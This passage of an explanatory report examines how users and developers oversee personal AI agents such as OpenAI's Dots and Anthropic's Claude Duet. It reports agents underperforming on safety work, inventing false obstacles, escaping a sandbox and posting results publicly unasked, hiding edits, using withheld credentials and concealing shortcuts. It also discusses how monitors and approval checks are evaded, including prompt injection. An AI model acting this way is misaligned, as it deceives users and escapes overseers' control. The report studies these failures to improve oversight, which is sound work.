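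OpenAI thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. The company found no evidence in the model's reasoning of a strategy to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research, but could not rule out motives that did not appear there. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon suggested that the model was uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to break rules. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that an aligned model would simply tell the user it did not want to help.

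Nanda's point matters more for oversight than the model's motive. Users who read "I won't write this part" can write it themselves or choose another tool, but users who read that the mail server rejected the request may spend an afternoon troubleshooting a server that works. A false obstacle is also easy to believe, because people expect an agent to exaggerate its successes and have less reason to question a failure.

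### When training penalises what a model admits

OpenAI looked for the cause in GPT-6 Astra's training. The gap between safety and capabilities tasks grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. In some tests, one of the automated graders gave higher scores for quietly doing less than for refusing openly or doing the full job. Training on one set of examples also made the model more likely to invent permission restrictions. When OpenAI subtracted that dataset's effect from the finished model, the gap disappeared. However, further experiments did not show that the dataset alone explained the behaviour, so the cause remains unsettled.

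*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, shows more directly how scoring can train a model not to mention what it does. It describes a training run that penalised shortcuts, which are ways to get a good score without doing the work as intended, when the model discussed them openly in its written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

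The penalty could apply only to shortcuts that appeared in the text, so a model could avoid it either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about fewer of them. Neither the score nor a count of the shortcuts mentioned in the text would show which had happened.

The finding concerns written reasoning, which can differ from messages to users. GPT-6 Astra sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it would leave something out, then left it out of the report. The finding therefore doesn't predict how many unauthorised emails an agent would hide from its user, but the same mechanism could apply to reports. If a company lowers an agent's score whenever it admits to having sent an email without permission, the agent can raise its score by sending fewer such emails or by admitting to fewer.

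A company can choose not to grade an agent's reasoning, but it can't easily leave reports ungraded, since users read them and they have to be good. It could grade them by checking each one against a log. The agent would get the same penalty for sending an unauthorised email whether or not it admitted it, and an extra penalty for leaving the email out of the report. It would then gain nothing by omitting what the log records, though it could still learn to omit whatever the log doesn't record. OpenAI's plan to reward correct behaviour after GPT-6.1 Astra also depends on whether the grader checks a log, because a grader that reads only the report may reward reports that merely look correct.

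### The email from Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it made available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. The *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape a closed-off computer and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The model escaped and emailed the researcher, who was not expecting the message, but it also did something nobody had requested.

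The email surprised the researcher, but the instructions had asked for it. The model then also posted details of what it had done on several hard-to-find but public websites. Anthropic calls this a "concerning and unasked-for effort to demonstrate its success".

Anthropic does not state whether the email mentioned the postings, or when the researcher learned of them. It describes the email before the postings. If events happened in that order, the email could at most have announced the postings in advance, and the researcher would have needed a second message to know they had gone up.

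An email that covered only the requested result would have been true and prompt but incomplete. For example, a user might ask an agent to invite eight friends to dinner and confirm when it has finished. The agent correctly reports that all eight invitations have gone out, but doesn't mention that it also posted the address and date on a public events page. The user has the confirmation they asked for, so they have no reason to ask anything else. People usually ask for reports on the task they set, but the actions they most need to know about may fall outside it.

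Other models, and agents in other tests, have also published material without being asked. An early version of Mythos Preview put internal technical material on a public GitHub page while preparing it for an Anthropic employee, who had not wanted it public. Engadget reports that OpenAI found more than 50 instances of its agents posting images from ChatGPT users to photo-sharing sites. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes another OpenAI test, in which an agent had the right answer to a question about lakes but lacked the web citation it needed, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that.

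Some early versions of Mythos Preview also concealed what they had done. One got the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, then reasoned that its final answer should not be too accurate. Another found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, and took steps to keep the edits out of the change history. Anthropic estimates that fewer than one in 100,000 interactions in internal testing involved attempts at concealment. That rate is much lower than OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, but the companies counted different behaviour in different ways, so the figures don't show which model was more honest.

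Anthropic found no clear cover-ups by the final version, and reports large reductions in important omissions and in misleading claims about the model's own actions. That is encouraging because the model was also far more capable than its predecessors. But the tests Anthropic ran regularly during training had not revealed how serious the problem was in the early versions, because they poorly imitated the long sessions on networked computers in which a personal agent works.

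### Omission, error and deception

A report can mislead a user in several ways. Suppose a user tells an agent to email the landlord asking for a lower rent and not to mention the user's new job, but the agent's email mentions it anyway.

| Type | What the agent reports | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "I've asked the landlord for a lower rent." | The sentence is true but leaves out the job |
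| Error | "I asked for a lower rent and didn't mention your job." | The model worked from a summary that kept the instruction but not the text of the email |
| Deception | "I asked for a lower rent and didn't mention your job." | The model had the text of the email, and its reasoning contains a decision to hide the mistake |

The last two reports are identical, so the user can't tell error from deception by reading them. An omission is also deception if it is deliberate. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, an earlier publication by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, defines covert actions as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". This definition covers deliberate omissions and deliberate false statements, but excludes honest mistakes.

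Even people who work with models every day struggle to tell whether a false report is a mistake or a deception. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay based mostly on experience with two Claude models, describes AIs that made up nonsensical excuses for stopping early, and says it is hard to tell whether the AIs believed their own excuses. An early version of Mythos Preview reported steps that it had not carried out. It could have been confused about what it had done, or it could have chosen to pass off unfinished work as complete.

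Unlike users, researchers can read the model's reasoning and examine the numerical activity inside it. When Anthropic examined this activity in the concealment cases, it found patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous. These patterns are indirect evidence, but they make an innocent mistake a less likely explanation.

Models' written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges an incident that could have influenced how Mythos Preview uses its reasoning. Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who is "deeply worried" by the trend and sees no good substitute for monitoring models' reasoning.

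Omissions, errors and deception need different remedies. To prevent omissions, the harness can require every report to list all messages sent, with their recipients. Errors become rarer if the harness gives the model the log entries when it writes the report. Neither measure would reliably stop deception, since a model that is hiding an email already has the facts. If a model is deceptive, the user would do better to hold messages for approval or stop using the model for anything sensitive.

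### What an independent log catches

In the rent example, the Sent folder contains the email with the sentence about the job, so it reveals the problem with each of the three reports. An action log can reveal an omission, an error or a deception in a report about any action it recorded, but it can't show whether a false statement was deliberate.

Logs can also help identify some false reports of obstacles. If an agent reports that Gmail refused to send a message, but the log shows no attempt, the obstacle did not exist. If the log shows that the agent moved a file shortly before reporting it missing, the agent caused the obstacle. If the agent says it searched three years of mail for a receipt but opened only 20 messages, the claim looks doubtful, though a keyword search might have made 20 enough.

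A log is much less useful for judging the quality of work. GPT-6 Astra's shortfall on safety tasks would have been hard to see in a list of commands, because a half-hearted attempt can contain the same kinds of commands as a good one. OpenAI needed paired tasks and a hidden list of criteria to measure it. Similarly, if an agent writes a weak complaint to an airline, the entry in the person's Sent folder will look ordinary. A log also wouldn't contain an obstacle that the model noticed but never acted on, such as its doubt about which clause of the lease applied.

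The log also has to be one that the agent can't alter or bypass. An early version of Mythos Preview kept its edits out of the change history that was meant to record them. Early versions also obtained login credentials for messaging services, which Anthropic had deliberately withheld. An agent that did this with a user's account could send a message without using the harness's mail tool. A log of that tool would not include the message, though the mail provider's own record would.

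Someone must then compare the log with the report. A user who trusts the report has little reason to do so, which lowers *q*, the share of errors noticed. A program could compare the two and alert the user only to a mismatch, such as a message in the log that the report leaves out.

Even an accurate log records only activity on its own service. In the Mythos Preview test, a mail provider's log would have shown one email to the researcher, as the instructions had requested. The public postings would have appeared only in a record of the computer's web traffic or on the websites where they were posted.

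## OpenAI's Dots: messages the user did not ask for

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes agents that contact their users on their own initiative. OpenAI launched them on September 29, 2026, running on GPT-6 Astra, the model that sometimes reported obstacles that did not exist. When an agent initiates contact, its reports are more likely to arrive too late, or among so many others that the user dismisses them. In either case, even an accurate report does little good.

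After a few days with a dot, Hoeijmakers (2026) describes in *ChatGPT Dots* the hope that it will tell the user when something important happens and otherwise leave them alone. Many users probably share this hope. The dot must therefore judge what is important, and if it wrongly stays silent, the user has no message to question.

### When a dot contacts its user

Some messages come from what OpenAI calls proactive research, in which a dot reads the sources its user has connected between conversations and looks for something useful. According to OpenAI's help page, as quoted by Search Engine Journal, a dot doing this research may only read what the user has opened to it and keep notes for itself. The research tools give it no direct way to write to anyone else, edit anything in a connected app, or operate a browser or computer. In an example from Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal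 agents*, a dot noticed that a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice, and sent it after the tester approved.

A scheduled check starts with an instruction from the user, who tells the dot what to look at, how often, and when to get in touch. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Plus now includes Dots* suggests a search every weekday for two-bedroom apartments under a certain rent, with an alert only if the listing allows cats and includes laundry. The suggested instruction also requires the dot to ask before contacting anyone.

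A dot also messages the user while working on a task the user assigned. According to Lupa.cz's *OpenAI konečně v Česku spouští očekávanou novinku*, it does so when it has a finished result, runs into a problem or needs a decision. Outside scheduled checks, the user usually hasn't set a threshold for messages, so the model largely decides what to message about.

Since October 28 some users have also been able to exchange texts with their dot through iMessage or RCS, the standard many Android phones use. OpenAI promised that "your dot can only text you" and that nobody else can text the dot, Engadget's *OpenAI now lets you text your Dot agent* (2026) reports. In early December this was still a trial for some Pro subscribers in the US, Canada and Mexico, according to Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026). The restriction covers only texting, so a dot with a connected Gmail account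 may still be able to email the user's friends.

The limits on research leave a similar gap. They apply to the tools a dot uses during research, but what it finds can lead it to act with other tools. Suppose a dot reads overnight that a client has not answered a proposal. It cannot send a reminder with its research tools, but if the user has allowed it to send reminders without asking, the published limits do not clearly prevent it from then emailing the client. Search Engine Journal reports only that follow-up actions go through the usual rules and checks. The tester with the unpaid invoice had a chance to refuse because the dot asked first, and under a looser rule it might not have asked.

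A dot can also surprise people just by reading their data. Dots share their app permissions with ChatGPT, its task-running mode ChatGPT Work, and the coding agent Codex. Someone who connected an inbox months ago to ask ChatGPT one question may therefore have made that inbox available to a dot for background research. When Muse sent Jason Aten a column idea drawn from his text messages, he could at least examine a database on his own Mac. A dot's saved memories are harder to trace because users cannot view or edit them individually. As with Instinct, disconnecting an app does not erase what the dot has already saved.

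### Which rules the user can loosen

Dots have built-in rules about when to act and when to ask. Users can adjust this behavior with Custom Rules, which let a dot take an action on its own, make it ask first, or block the action. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also promises "a separate check before dots act". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* says this check, called auto-review, covers actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information.

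| Rule | Effect | Can the user loosen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on background research | The dot can only read and keep private notes | No |
| Built-in action rules | Set when the dot acts and when it asks | Partly, through Custom Rules |
| Custom Rules | Allow an action, require approval or block it | Yes |
| Auto-review | Compares an action with the user's instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements | Apparently not, but looser instructions may let more through |
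| Approval of purchases | Holds each purchase for the user | No |
| Password changes | Leave the change to the user | No |

Auto-review is an *automated action check*, in which a separate model or classifier judges a proposed action before it runs. It can catch a dot that strays from its instructions, but it is less help when the instructions are too broad. If Matt Robb had given a dot the permission he gave Muse, its messages would have matched his instructions, because it would have been sending an approved template to people he had agreed to answer. OpenAI's safety requirements might still have stopped the dot from sending a home address to strangers, depending on how the check weighs those requirements against the user's permission.

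OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated work environments with the default confirmation policy. It classed 3% of outcomes as misaligned, compared with 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests were deliberately difficult, so the 3% does not predict how often a dot will go wrong in someone's inbox. The figure also does not cover a dot that a user has allowed to send email without asking, because the tests used the default policy.

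Some rules people write for their dots are weaker than they look. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* recommends forbidding a dot to send any email until the user has approved its exact wording and recipients, and adds that approving one message does not permit later ones. This rule would have suited Robb. But the article also warns that telling a dot to respect privacy does not restrict its access. A user who never wants it to read medical correspondence would do better to disconnect the account containing those messages.

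### Tabs opening on a locked Mac

In November, Harveen Singh Chadha reported a notice that ChatGPT was using a locked Mac, and said browser tabs had opened unprompted. This is one user's account, and OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly.

A dot normally works on a computer that OpenAI runs in the cloud. According to Lupa.cz, it can use the user's own machine only with express permission, and only while that machine is on, online and running the ChatGPT desktop app. Locking a Mac does not in itself prevent this, because programs can keep running behind the lock screen.

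Chadha's report does not establish whether background research opened the tabs. If it did, it broke OpenAI's stated limit, since research tools are not supposed to control a browser or computer. But a dot could have been carrying out an assigned or scheduled task, to which the research limits do not apply. The notice referred to ChatGPT, so the work might also have come from another part of the product, such as Codex. In either of these cases, the activity could have been within the rules and still have surprised the computer's owner.

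A record of when the task started, what triggered it and which permission covered the Mac would answer much of the question. The browser history would also help, because a browser can reopen old tabs or receive them from another device without any agent. If the tabs matched an assignment, the main fault would be in how ChatGPT had explained the permission or announced the work. It would be much more troubling if they matched a research note but no assignment.

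The notice was still useful because it connected the activity with ChatGPT. Someone who found only the open tabs might have suspected a burglar or a virus. But a notice that ChatGPT is using a Mac does not show whether it is checking train times or writing to a customer, and a user who is at work while the Mac is at home needs to know.

That person also needs a way to stop it. Pausing the dot may not be enough, because according to Thesis9, separate tasks in Work or Codex and scheduled tasks may keep running. If one of them is opening the tabs, the tabs could keep opening after the pause. Quitting the desktop app, which a dot's access to the Mac depends on, should cut off that access, but the user has to be near the machine. Summer Yue had the same difficulty when she ran to her Mac mini to stop OpenClaw.

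### What a notification has to do

A notification helps a user oversee an agent only if it arrives while the user can still change what the agent does. The user has to see a notification about a single email before the agent sends it, but when the agent is sending a series of ten, a notification after the first could still let the user stop or change the other nine.

The notice also has to state the action and the recipient. "I've followed up on the invoice" could mean that the dot looked for a payment, wrote a draft or sent a demand to the client's finance director. Tom's Guide makes a similar distinction between finding a refund policy, submitting a refund request and receiving a refund. A clearer notice would read "Payment reminder to Dana Ruiz, leaving at 14:30". The user could spot a wrong name from the lock screen and open the full text with one tap.

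The notification should include a way to stop that particular action, wherever it is running. Users can open a dot's browser and take over, and the activity view now rolling out to subscribers lets them review results and delete assignments. These controls help someone who already knows which task is causing trouble, but a user with half an hour before an email is sent should not have to work out whether the task belongs to a dot, to Codex or to a schedule. The harness would also have to handle the stop directly, because a "stop" sent to the model as another message can fail for the same reason Yue's did.

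Finally, an important notification has to stand out from routine ones. Dots make this difficult because scheduled reports and research updates arrive in the same conversation as everything else. One thread can hold a morning list of appointments, news of a cheaper television and notice of an email about to go to the landlord. A text can reach someone who rarely opens ChatGPT, but it arrives among messages from friends. Claude Duet separates news from decisions more clearly by putting news in a morning brief and requests for decisions on approval cards.

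An early tester of dots got repeated permission requests and also missed messages. One person's experience doesn't show how common either problem is, but the two can easily make each other worse. Someone who has just confirmed the same permission for the third time has little reason to read the next notification carefully. OpenAI's December update made dots less likely to ask again for a permission the user has already given, which should reduce the repetition but also gives the user fewer chances to notice that the recipient has changed.

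Users can reduce the number of alerts themselves, and Tom's Guide suggests sensible thresholds, such as an alert only for a price drop of 20% or more. Thresholds work well for prices, but it is much harder to put a number on whether an email will embarrass someone. A simpler rule might work better, where every message to another person counts as important, however harmless it seems. Katie Jacobs Stanton, for example, would have wanted to hear about her email even though it was innocuous.

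The article also recommends quiet hours from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m. and at weekends, when the dot would send the user only urgent notifications. That is reasonable for the user's evening, but if the dot may still send email during those hours, a message it classifies as routine and sends just after 8 p.m. on Friday could go unreported until 8 a.m. on Monday, about 60 hours later. Applying the quiet hours to outgoing messages as well would fix this.

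Silence is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the dot found nothing or that it never looked. On the Plus plan, a dot that reaches its daily work limit cannot start new tasks in other threads until the limit resets. If a user is waiting to hear about a court date, a day without messages does not prove that no letter came. A line in a daily summary, such as "Checked your inbox at 8:00 and 16:00, nothing from the court", would remove most of the doubt if the harness filled in the times from its own records.

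### What interruptions do to attention

Experiments with phones support sending fewer notifications, but not stopping them entirely. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 237 people to receive notifications as usual, in hourly batches, in three batches a day, or not at all for two weeks. The people with three batches a day reported feeling more attentive, more productive and less stressed than those with ordinary notifications. Those who received none gained few of these benefits and felt more anxious about missing something.

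The results are consistent with summarizing a dot's routine findings once or twice a day. They are less informative about oversight, because Fitz and colleagues measured how people felt, not whether they caught mistakes. A four-hour delay usually does little harm for an ordinary notification, but it is too long when a dot has accepted a rent increase the user didn't want.

Hospitals have much stronger evidence of what happens when nearly every alert is unimportant. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm from bedside monitors in five intensive care units over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, of which about 380,000 were audible, or 187 audible alarms per bed per day. The researchers examined 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 88.8% were false.

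False alarms waste nurses' time, and a long run of them may also slow the response to the next alarm. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed care in a children's hospital and judged that 87.1% of alarms in intensive care and 99.0% on an ordinary ward had needed no action. Nurses took longer to respond when they had heard more of these needless alarms in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so a demanding shift could account for part of the delay, but the pattern is still what you would expect if people learn from experience how seldom an alarm matters.

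The proportion of alerts that matter may carry over from nurses to dot users better than the volume does. No dot produces 187 audible alerts a day, and a dot's user has no professional duty to respond, as a nurse does. But suppose a dot sends 20 notifications a day and the user ought to stop one action a week. Only one notification in 140 then matters, a lower share than on the children's ward. If the dot puts its routine findings in a summary and sends separate alerts only for its two outgoing messages a day, one alert in 14 matters. The user is still alerted to the bad message, and has far less reason to ignore the alert.

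The timing of messages can matter as much as their number. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025), 18 programmers worked with an assistant that answered only when prompted and with versions that offered help on their own. The proactive versions made the programmers more efficient but disrupted their work. The disruption eased when the assistant showed what it was doing and where in the code it was working.

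For *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional developers for five days as they used an AI assistant that made 229 unprompted suggestions. Developers engaged with 52% of suggestions that came at a natural break, such as just after saving a finished piece of work to the project. They dismissed 62% of those that came in the middle of a task, for instance after they turned down an edit. They took 45.4 seconds to make sense of well-timed suggestions, compared with 101.4 seconds for help they had requested.

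Both studies were small, and both concerned programmers, whose software can detect a natural break fairly easily. A dot can tell from the calendar that a meeting ends at 10:30, but not whether the user is then walking to the next one. Waiting for a good moment can also conflict with oversight. A suggestion loses little by waiting, but if an action is already under way, the user may learn of it too late to stop it. A dot could avoid this by holding the action until the good moment comes.

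### An alert, a digest and a log

Suppose a user's rule allows a dot to send payment reminders to clients. At 14:00 the dot finds an invoice marked unpaid and schedules a firm reminder for 14:30. The user knows that the client paid in cash that morning, but the dot has no record of it. The dot could report the reminder in an instant alert at 14:00, in a digest at 18:00, or in a log that the user can open at any time.

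| Requirement | Instant alert | Daily digest | Log the user must open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives in time | Yes, if the user sees it by 14:30 | No, it comes three and a half hours after the email | Only if the user happens to look in that half hour |
| States action and recipient | Yes, in a line or two | Yes, if the summary keeps the details | Yes, and it can include the whole email |
| Offers a working stop | Yes, if it has a button that holds the email | Not for this email, but the user can change the rule | Yes, while the email is still waiting |
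| Stands out | Yes, if alerts are rare | Partly, since the reminder may be one item of twelve | No |

The alert works best here, but only because the email waits half an hour and the user is free to see the alert in that time. For a user in a two-hour meeting, the alert works no better than the digest.

The digest arrives too late to stop this email, but it can help the user control later ones. A user who sees "Reminder sent to Dana Ruiz, invoice 114" at 18:00 can apologise that evening, then tell the dot to ask before sending any more reminders. If the digest reads "Followed up on three outstanding items", the user won't know whom to apologise to unless the harness adds the list of recipients.

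OpenAI's activity view is the closest thing dots have to a log. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* reports that the view sorts a dot's activity into work in progress, scheduled and completed. The scheduled entries could be the most valuable for oversight because they show the user actions before they happen. But the user has to remember to check the view, and people hand errands to an agent partly to stop thinking about them. A log works better as a record that an alert links to, or as evidence after a complaint, where its detail helps.

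A digest can also prevent mistakes if the dot holds its outgoing email until the user has read the digest. Three digests a day, at 9:00, 13:00 and 18:00, would roughly match the schedule that suited people best in the phone experiment. An email written at a random time between 9:00 and 18:00 would wait an average of about 2.3 hours for the next digest, and one written just after 18:00 would wait 15 hours. Most payment reminders can wait that long, and the user would review several drafts in one sitting instead of stopping for each one.

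If the user can approve a whole batch of drafts with one button, they may approve some without reading them. Some replies also can't wait for the evening digest. A dot could send a separate alert for those, but it would have to recognise which ones are urgent, and a landlord who wants a quick answer may not need one. The user could give the dot a short list of people whose messages justify an interruption, and leave all other replies for the next digest.

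## Claude Duet: approval before a message is sent

Anthropic opened a research preview of its personal agent, Claude Duet, on October 21, 2026. Duet can hold an outgoing message until the user approves it on a card that shows the recipient and the text. At launch Anthropic promised this for messages in general, but a later description mentions only "potentially sensitive" ones. Most public information about the safeguards comes from Anthropic, and users have had little chance to test them because Duet still has a waiting list.

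### One email, from draft to sending

Anthropic's product page *Claude Duet* includes a sample conversation with the owner of a group of cafés who is raising money from an investment firm called Harbor. The owner writes "Send the deck to Elena at Harbor." Duet replies that it has drafted the email with a link to the data room, the shared folder where investors examine a company's documents. It then asks "Send from you?" and shows the email with its recipient and subject.

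The owner had asked only for the deck. Duet added the link to the folder, where it had recently put the company's ownership table and a lease with the owner's permission. Investors usually see such documents, so the link may be welcome, but an owner could well prefer to hold them back until after the first meeting. The card lets the owner notice the link before the message is sent to Elena.

Duet's model, Claude Opus 5.5, drafts the email on a cloud computer but cannot send it by itself. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* explains that a separate service adds the sign-in token when a request goes to a connected app. The token stays outside the agent's workspace, so a model that tried to skip approval and send the email through Gmail directly would not have the token it needed.

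A classifier then checks the outgoing text for sensitive information. Duet must never send passwords, full card and bank account numbers, or government identification numbers, even if the user asks. Health and financial details need the user's explicit consent, which can take the form of an instruction to send them. The owner's instruction probably covers the figures in the deck, but it is less clear whether it covers the data room, which the owner never mentioned. If the classifier blocks a message, Duet can remove the sensitive part and submit a new version for approval. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier may miss sensitive information or flag harmless messages. Links are hard to check because a classifier that reads the email may not open the linked documents.

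The automated action check tests whether the email matches what the user intended. An email that accepts a rent increase may contain nothing private, so the classifier for sensitive information would let it through. The action check could still stop it if the user had asked only for a summary of the landlord's offer.

The approval card shows the proposed action, its destination and its content, including the recipients. If the user approves, the service attaches the token and the email goes out. If the user does nothing, the email should remain unsent. This arrangement is level 5 on the automation scale. In the sample conversation, a card for a $640 permit fee expires after eight minutes. An expiry time would suit some emails too, because a reply can become outdated while it waits for approval.

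### Why the card sits outside the model

If Duet instead asked for permission in the chat, the model would read the answer as part of the same text that includes any emails it has opened. An attacker could send the café owner an email saying that the owner has already approved forwarding the ownership table to a certain address, and the model might mistake this for the owner's consent.

The app shows the request on a card and sends the user's tap to the harness. The model cannot produce a tap. As Help Net Security puts it, nothing the agent reads can answer the card. Compaction, which may have removed Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw, cannot remove the approval requirement.

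A hidden instruction can still affect the card's contents. It might lead the model to add a recipient whose name resembles a colleague's, and a user who approves it without reading would send the email to the attacker. Anthropic therefore also runs the action check outside the model that performs the task, so that an instruction on a web page does not control both the draft and the check on it.

The card also has to show the actual message. If it showed a description written by the model instead, such as "Reply to Elena with the deck", the owner might approve the message without ever learning about the link. The harness must then send exactly the text the owner saw, and any later change should require a new card.

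Approval before sending is harder to enforce on websites. Duet has its own browser for services it cannot reach through a connector. A request to Gmail to send a message identifies the action, but on a web page the same action may be a click on a button marked "Continue". The software has to work out that the click will send a message before it can show an approval card. According to NDTV Profit's *What Is Claude Duet?*, users cannot yet view the browser, so they could not watch for messages the software failed to recognize.

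### What needs approval, and what does not

Anthropic's rules depend on the type of action:

| Treatment | Actions |
|---|---|
| Banned, even with approval | Getting into someone else's account, trading securities, moving money between bank accounts, sharing passwords or full card, bank account or government identification numbers |
| Approval every time | Payments, creating accounts |
| Approval, though perhaps not in every case | Sending messages, signing documents, deleting information, signing in |
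| Explicit consent, which an instruction can supply | Sharing health or financial details |
| No question to the user if the automated check allows it | Other actions, which presumably include drafting replies and preparing documents |

Punto Informatico's *Claude Duet* includes signing in on the list. The last row is based on The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent*, which reports that a classifier approves the remaining actions. Background routines follow the same rules, so a task that reaches a payment at 3 a.m. should wait until the user wakes up.

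Anthropic does not rely on approval for every action, and bans some outright. A user who taps a card without reading it can still lose money on a purchase, but cannot use Duet to sell shares. Purchases also go through a digital wallet, either Stripe's Link or Shopify's Shop Pay. In the sample conversation, the owner approves the permit fee in Link, so a second company should have a record of the approval. An email has no equivalent record, because the Sent folder shows that it was sent but not that the user approved it.

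### Every message, or only sensitive ones?

ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026) quotes Anthropic's launch promise that Duet is "designed to ask before it sends a message". The promise also covers payments, signatures and deletions. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* quotes a broader launch statement from Anthropic, that Duet "checks with you before it acts on your behalf".

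Anthropic promised more detail on safety within days, according to Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*. Help Net Security's later, more detailed account says that Duet asks users to approve actions "such as sending potentially sensitive messages". This is the outlet's paraphrase, so it may be narrower than Anthropic's own wording.

An email about a medical test would produce a card under both the launch promise and the later wording. A message such as "Thanks, see you Thursday" would produce one under the launch promise but might not under the later wording. Katie Jacobs Stanton's complaint about Instinct concerned a similarly innocuous email.

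Anthropic's product page is ambiguous on this point. It says that Duet "waits for your ok when it matters", which leaves room for judgement. In the sample conversation, Duet shows the owner the email to Elena even though the owner has just asked for it, which fits the broader promise. But after the owner pays the permit fee, Duet reports "I asked the county for Nov 6 or 7", and the page shows no separate approval for that request. The dates may have been on the form that went with the payment, and the conversation is an advertisement rather than a record of a real session. Even so, Duet seems to make a routine request to an outsider and tell the owner afterwards.

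Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) announce the preview and list no later change to Duet up to November 12. The company may therefore have meant the same rule all along and described it loosely at launch. Two other details favour the narrower reading. Help Net Security lists payments and account creation, but not messages, as examples of actions that need approval every time. It also quotes Anthropic's concern that too many requests "teach people to tap through them" and the company's plan to keep adjusting how often Duet requests approval. A user would be wise to assume that Duet may send some routine messages without an approval card, although Anthropic's public wording does not establish this.

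If so, a lot depends on what "sensitive" means. A message can be sensitive because of what it reveals or because of what it does. "Yes, that works for us" reveals almost nothing but could commit the café owner to a ten-year lease. A classifier trained to find private information would be poorly suited to catching that message.

In August, 9to5Google reported that the ordinary Claude app could now send replies from Gmail, and that it asks for approval by default but lets users change this. Apps connected to Claude carry over to Duet. It is unclear whether a relaxed approval setting does too, so someone who has turned approval off in Claude would need to check before relying on Duet's cards.

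### The automated check

Duet's check comes from auto mode, which Anthropic built for its coding agent, Claude Code. In an engineering post, Anthropic describes auto mode as a middle ground between reviewing every action by hand and having no guardrails. It has two layers, one that examines what Claude reads and one that examines what Claude does.

Anthropic built the check partly because of incidents involving its own engineers. Claude had deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and it had copied an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these incidents to an overeager model taking initiative the user had not intended. No attacker was involved, so a filter for malicious instructions would not have been enough.

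In Claude Code, every tool request goes through the classifier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions by default* (2026) reports that after a block, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness goes back to manual approval. This limit helps because a model that keeps rephrasing a forbidden request may eventually find a version that passes.

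Two outside groups tested the check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, simulated attacks designed to expose its weaknesses. The check missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs tried 720 prompt injections against Claude models in auto mode and none succeeded, though the true success rate for those attacks could be as high as about 0.4%. On the same benchmark, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when its coding agent had full access, and 5.83% when OpenAI's own automated check was on. That check therefore stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The comparison between companies is weaker, because the tests left out safeguards built into each company's browser extensions.

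These results come from coding work and deliberate attacks, and email is probably harder to judge. An email accepting a higher rent looks ordinary, unlike a command that erases a customer database, which looks dangerous in almost any project. Whether the email is a mistake depends on what the user wants, which may not be written down. Anthropic also tested Duet itself, including with scenarios that encouraged it to exceed its authority, but Help Net Security's account gives no error rates for those tests.

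### Confirmations in earlier agents

OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used websites through its own browser, already asked for confirmation in January 2025. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a trial of 100 ordinary tasks without this safeguard, in which the model made 13 mistakes that would have bothered a user. Most were easy to reverse, but one was an email to the wrong person. OpenAI then trained the model to ask before it finalised an order or sent an email. Across 607 test tasks in 20 categories, it asked, on average, in 92% of the cases where it should have.

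The remaining 8% show the weakness of letting the model decide when to ask. If it failed to recognise an important step, it went ahead without asking. Operator also had a watch mode for email sites, which paused the work if the user looked away. ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator in the summer of 2025, also asked before consequential actions and required the user to supervise critical tasks such as sending email.

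Watch mode doesn't suit an agent whose main appeal is that it works while the user is asleep. OpenAI's dots instead combine rules that the user can adjust with an automated check of each action, and they still require confirmation for purchases. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, has also adopted automated checks. According to its help page, it now offers a manual mode, formerly called "Ask before acting", an automatic mode in which Claude reviews each action for safety and asks when needed, and a mode that skips approvals.

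### When is it worth asking?

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, examines the trade-off between asking a user and acting without asking. It describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that chance, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar without asking. Horvitz chose between these options by comparing their expected value.

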